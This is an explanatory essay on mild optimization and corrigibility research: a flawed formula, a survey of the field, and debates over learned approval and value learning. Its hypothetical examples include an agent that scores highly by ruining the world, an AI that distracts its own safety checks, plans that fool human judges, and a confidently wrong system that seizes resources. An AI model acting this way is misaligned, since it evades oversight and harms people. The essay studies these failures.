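Suppose there are only two sets of values, equally likely, and the agent can serve either set or ruin the world. Serving one set is worth 10 according to that set and 0 according to the other, and a ruined world is worth −100 according to both. An agent that always serves the values expressed in the principal's actions scores 5. Another agent serves the expressed values when they differ from the principal's real values, but ruins the world when they match. It scores 55, because ruining the world makes the second term very negative, and the two terms cancel when v and v′ are the same. Real people's actions usually express their values, so this agent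 would normally ruin the world.

Harms published this flaw in 2025, along with possible repairs, and concluded that the formula should be kept only as a cautionary example. The formula also relied on a fixed distribution, over people's values rather than actions or outcomes. Its failure leaves Cora's mildness without a working mathematical definition but doesn't refute the informal proposal.

### The research record

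Work on mild optimization has been sparse for most of its history. By April 2024, LessWrong listed 20 posts on the subject:

| Year | Posts |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 2 |
| 2015 | 1 |
| 2017 | 1 |
| 2018 | 2 |
| 2019 | 2 |
| 2022 | 2 |
| 2023 | 10 |

The 2023 posts include *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* by Jeremy Gillen and two posts about work at AI Safety Camp, which organizes short research projects. One is a report by Gillen and four others, and the other is Heitzig's announcement of the SatisfIA project. Six of the 20 posts are about quantilizers, and none of the titles mentions measuring optimization. But the list omits *Optimisation Measures* and Altair's introduction to optimization, both from 2023.

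MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel ended *Optimisation Measures* by saying they didn't plan to keep working on the question for now and inviting others to continue. But MacDermott later helped develop the measure of goal-directedness published in 2024. Dima, Fischer and their co-authors extended aspiration-based designs to several quantities, also in 2024. In 2025, Abel and colleagues argued that agency depends on a frame, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested language models on bounded targets. McCane's search for a canonical reward followed in 2026.

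It is therefore an overstatement to say that the field as a whole has stalled. Researchers are still building and testing agents that don't maximize, and measuring related properties. Progress is much harder to find on the narrower problem of measuring optimization strength without an external reference distribution. Among the later work, the goal-directedness measure comes closest, but its scores still depend on how someone lists the available actions.

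Surveys of the field also show that mild optimization has become a minor topic. Arb Research's third annual review of technical AI safety, published in 2025, has an entry for systems that satisfice instead of maximizing. According to the entry, if designers fail to specify a superintelligent agent's preferences exactly, satisficing might leave people a share of the reachable universe instead of nothing. It might even turn out to be a way to achieve full alignment. By comparison, the reviewers estimate that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on "iterative alignment", which adjusts language models by optimizing their output.

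Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 13 central problems and counts the research agendas that address each. Twenty-four agendas address the difficulty of specifying human values, 29 address goals that generalize wrongly, and 6 address corrigibility. Mild optimization isn't one of the 13, although a satisficing agenda could count toward several of them. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and mostly found work that was already easy to describe and publish, so they could have missed an early attempt at a new definition.

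Even Harms's broader proposal has produced little experimental work. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Harms said that essentially nobody had followed it up with benchmarks, training runs or papers testing the idea.

### Why progress has been slow

There may be no single definition of optimization strength. The test cases already conflict, since a measure that treats pressing a button as easy may miss the lazy agent. Proposition 1 also shows that several natural conditions together lead back to expected utility. In *Optimisation Measures*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel themselves gave two reasons why the search might be misguided. Utility functions may already be the right concept, since they measure optimization directly, or the right concept may depend only on rankings and not on utilities. One reader thought that both concepts were real and that maximizing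 utility was a special case of optimization with additional structure.

These doubts are documented, but it is only an inference that they caused people to stop. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel gave no reason for stopping, and they didn't consider the question closed, since they thought measures over a sequence of steps were the most interesting direction for future work.

Work may also have slowed because the hardest part is difficult to test. Taylor and colleagues suggested building games like the classic Atari ones, with glitches that only a particularly clever player could exploit, and comparing methods for scoring well without using the glitches. Carey's experiments with flawed rewards took a similar approach. But an agent in such a game usually can't rewrite itself or start a stronger agent. A designer can add a second robot, as Armstrong did in his grid example, but must then decide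 in advance what that robot can do.

Harms describes a more general difficulty by comparing AI development to car repair. An engineer can change parts until an engine stops making a grinding noise, then drive the car to check that the fault is gone. The equivalent test of a powerful AI could be catastrophic. Without a good theory, developers may remove every warning sign they can see and leave the fault in place. This is a strong argument that success in small tests would prove little. It doesn't explain the lack of activity as well, because researchers have run small tests of quantilizers and aspirations anyway. Language-model agents that write and run programs may also make some tests of delegation easier than they were in 2016.

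The KL penalty may have reduced the demand for a new definition of optimization strength. Developers who train a language model already have a reference distribution, which is the model they started from. They can adjust the penalty's weight, β, and look at the answers without asking whether a given number of bits means the same thing in every task. The penalty's common use is documented, but its effect on research into mild optimization is an inference.

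The dates don't support that inference very well. LessWrong lists only eight posts from 2011 to 2019, before developers routinely used the penalty to train chatbots, and ten from 2023, when its use was widespread. The penalty may explain why large companies don't pay for this research, but interest was low before the penalty became common. Taylor and colleagues also wouldn't have accepted it as a substitute, because they considered solutions unsatisfactory if they worked for current systems but would predictably fail for highly capable ones.

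There is better evidence that people moved to other work. The agenda that included mild optimization was a new project at MIRI when the institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) presented it. Eight years later, Harms was working there on corrigibility as a single goal. Gillen, who wrote about soft optimization in 2023 and has since left MIRI, argues against Harms's proposal in *AI Corrigibility Debate*. Gillen's criticisms helped persuade Harms that the proposal had serious flaws. Some of the same people are still working on related problems, but these moves don't show why they changed direction.

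Much of the work in 2023 also came from short projects. The soft-optimization team and SatisfIA were both AI Safety Camp projects, and the experiments on aspiration-based Q-learning came from a two-month internship. Short projects can produce a formula or a simulation, but a definition that covers self-modification probably takes longer. The number of posts in 2023 may therefore make both that year's activity and the later decline look larger than they were.

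The corrigibility proposals suggest another explanation for the slowdown, though it is also an inference. In 2016 mild optimization was a research problem of its own. By 2022 it was one of more than a dozen rules, and Harms treats it as a consequence of corrigibility. Anyone who accepts Harms's view has little reason to define mildness separately and would do better to work on corrigibility.

### Can a system learn what is too much?

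Some researchers think a definition is unnecessary because people can recognize an excessive plan when they see one. A comment on Arbital, probably by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes an AI whose user asks it to paint all the cars pink. The AI treats the request as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve, considering both whether a step gets cars painted and what side effects it has. If people reject plans with huge side effects, the AI can learn to avoid such plans without a formal definition.

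The commenter gives several reasons to start this way. Turning a vague philosophical question into a learning problem makes it precise, because success then means a higher reward in some training environment. Researchers can find the hard parts by experiment and concentrate on those. Future researchers will have better learning systems, so people today should work on problems that learning cannot solve. Learned solutions have also usually outperformed hand-written rules. The commenter might still accept something like Yudkowsky's approach later, for problems that prove especially difficult and important.

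Yudkowsky replied that experiments might not settle the disagreement before a failure became catastrophic. A small system that seems to learn the concept perfectly may have succeeded only because its test problems were the same kind as its training problems, so its success doesn't test the critical assumption that it will generalize to very different situations. If a small system fails, defenders of the approach can say that a more powerful one would do better. Yudkowsky also thought it dangerous to rely on a system whose workings nobody understands on an abstract level, but he didn't object to pursuing both approaches in parallel.

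Learning from approval would handle the simplest version of the car painter. Someone who sees a plan that uses up a galaxy will reject it, even if it raises the probability of success. But if the AI searches for the plan with the highest predicted approval, it is optimizing a learned measure that may contain errors. A hard enough search could find a plan that looks excellent to the people judging it only because they can't see what is wrong with it. Designers therefore still have to decide how hard the AI should search, even though predicted approval has replaced the original goal.

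Christiano gave a reason for optimism in the discussion of Yudkowsky's invitation. Among systems that people rate as performing well, he expects corrigible and incorrigible ones to form two separate groups. A gap between the groups would let a system learn the distinction quickly, because the boundary could fall anywhere in the gap. One reader wondered whether the groups would still be separate among messy, real plans, where an AI might argue about philosophy or distract its own safety checks.

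A clear gap between plans that qualify and plans that don't seems less likely for mildness than for corrigibility. Between applying one coat of paint and losing a galaxy, there are plans that add a second coat, a locked garage, a camera, a guard and a private army, each going only slightly further than the last. People could still label the extremes reliably, which may be enough to prevent the worst plans, but they would disagree about where to put the boundary. Learning mildness from their labels would therefore require choosing judges and examples instead of a reference distribution.

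### Does a better learner need less mildness?

Roger Dearnaley argues in *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner* (2023) that some of the need for mildness will disappear as systems become more capable. A value learner is a system that tries to find out what people value and act on it. According to Dearnaley, one that was constantly misled by errors in its own estimates, or couldn't reason when probabilities were unknown, would also be bad at science and engineering, which would limit how dangerous it could be. Correcting the weakness would make it both safer and more capable. When a survey cited the post as a critique of mild optimization, he replied that its point was slightly broader, but agreed that mildness should become less necessary for such systems.

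The car example shows how this could work. Suppose a system initially expects plans to have a value of 5, with a variance of 1, and its estimates contain random errors. It estimates the value of the body shop at 8, with an error variance of 0.25, and of commandeering the town's paint at 9, with an error variance of 9 because it has never seen anyone do that. If all these uncertainties follow bell curves, a careful reasoner moves each estimate back toward 5:

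- Body shop: 5 + 3 · 1/(1 + 0.25) = 7.4
- Commandeering the paint: 5 + 4 · 1/(1 + 9) = 5.4

The system takes the car to the body shop even though it is maximizing expected value. It looks mild because it accounts for the unreliability of its estimates of unusual plans. But if it wrongly sets both error variances to 0.25, it calculates an expected value of 8.2 for commandeering the paint and chooses that plan. The initial expectation of 5 also acts as a reference distribution over plan values. A good learner may be able to derive it from experience, so nobody has to choose it directly, but ordinary experience may be a poor guide to untried plans.

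Taylor and colleagues had already objected to relying on value learning. A system that is unsure what people want has a reason to be careful, but if it became confidently wrong, the dangerous incentives would return immediately. For example, it might conclude that people ultimately value only the sensation of pleasure, then acquire vast resources to put as many of them as possible on opiates. Even a system that is good at science could make this mistake, because it could model the world accurately and still be wrong about what matters.

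Dearnaley acknowledges that his claim applies only to value learners. A system with a fixed goal could use the same skill to pursue that goal more effectively, and its better estimates would not make it stop. Harms objects even to a value learner that has learned correctly, because he thinks an agent that knows exactly what its principal wants deep down should still not optimize for it unless the principal tells it to.
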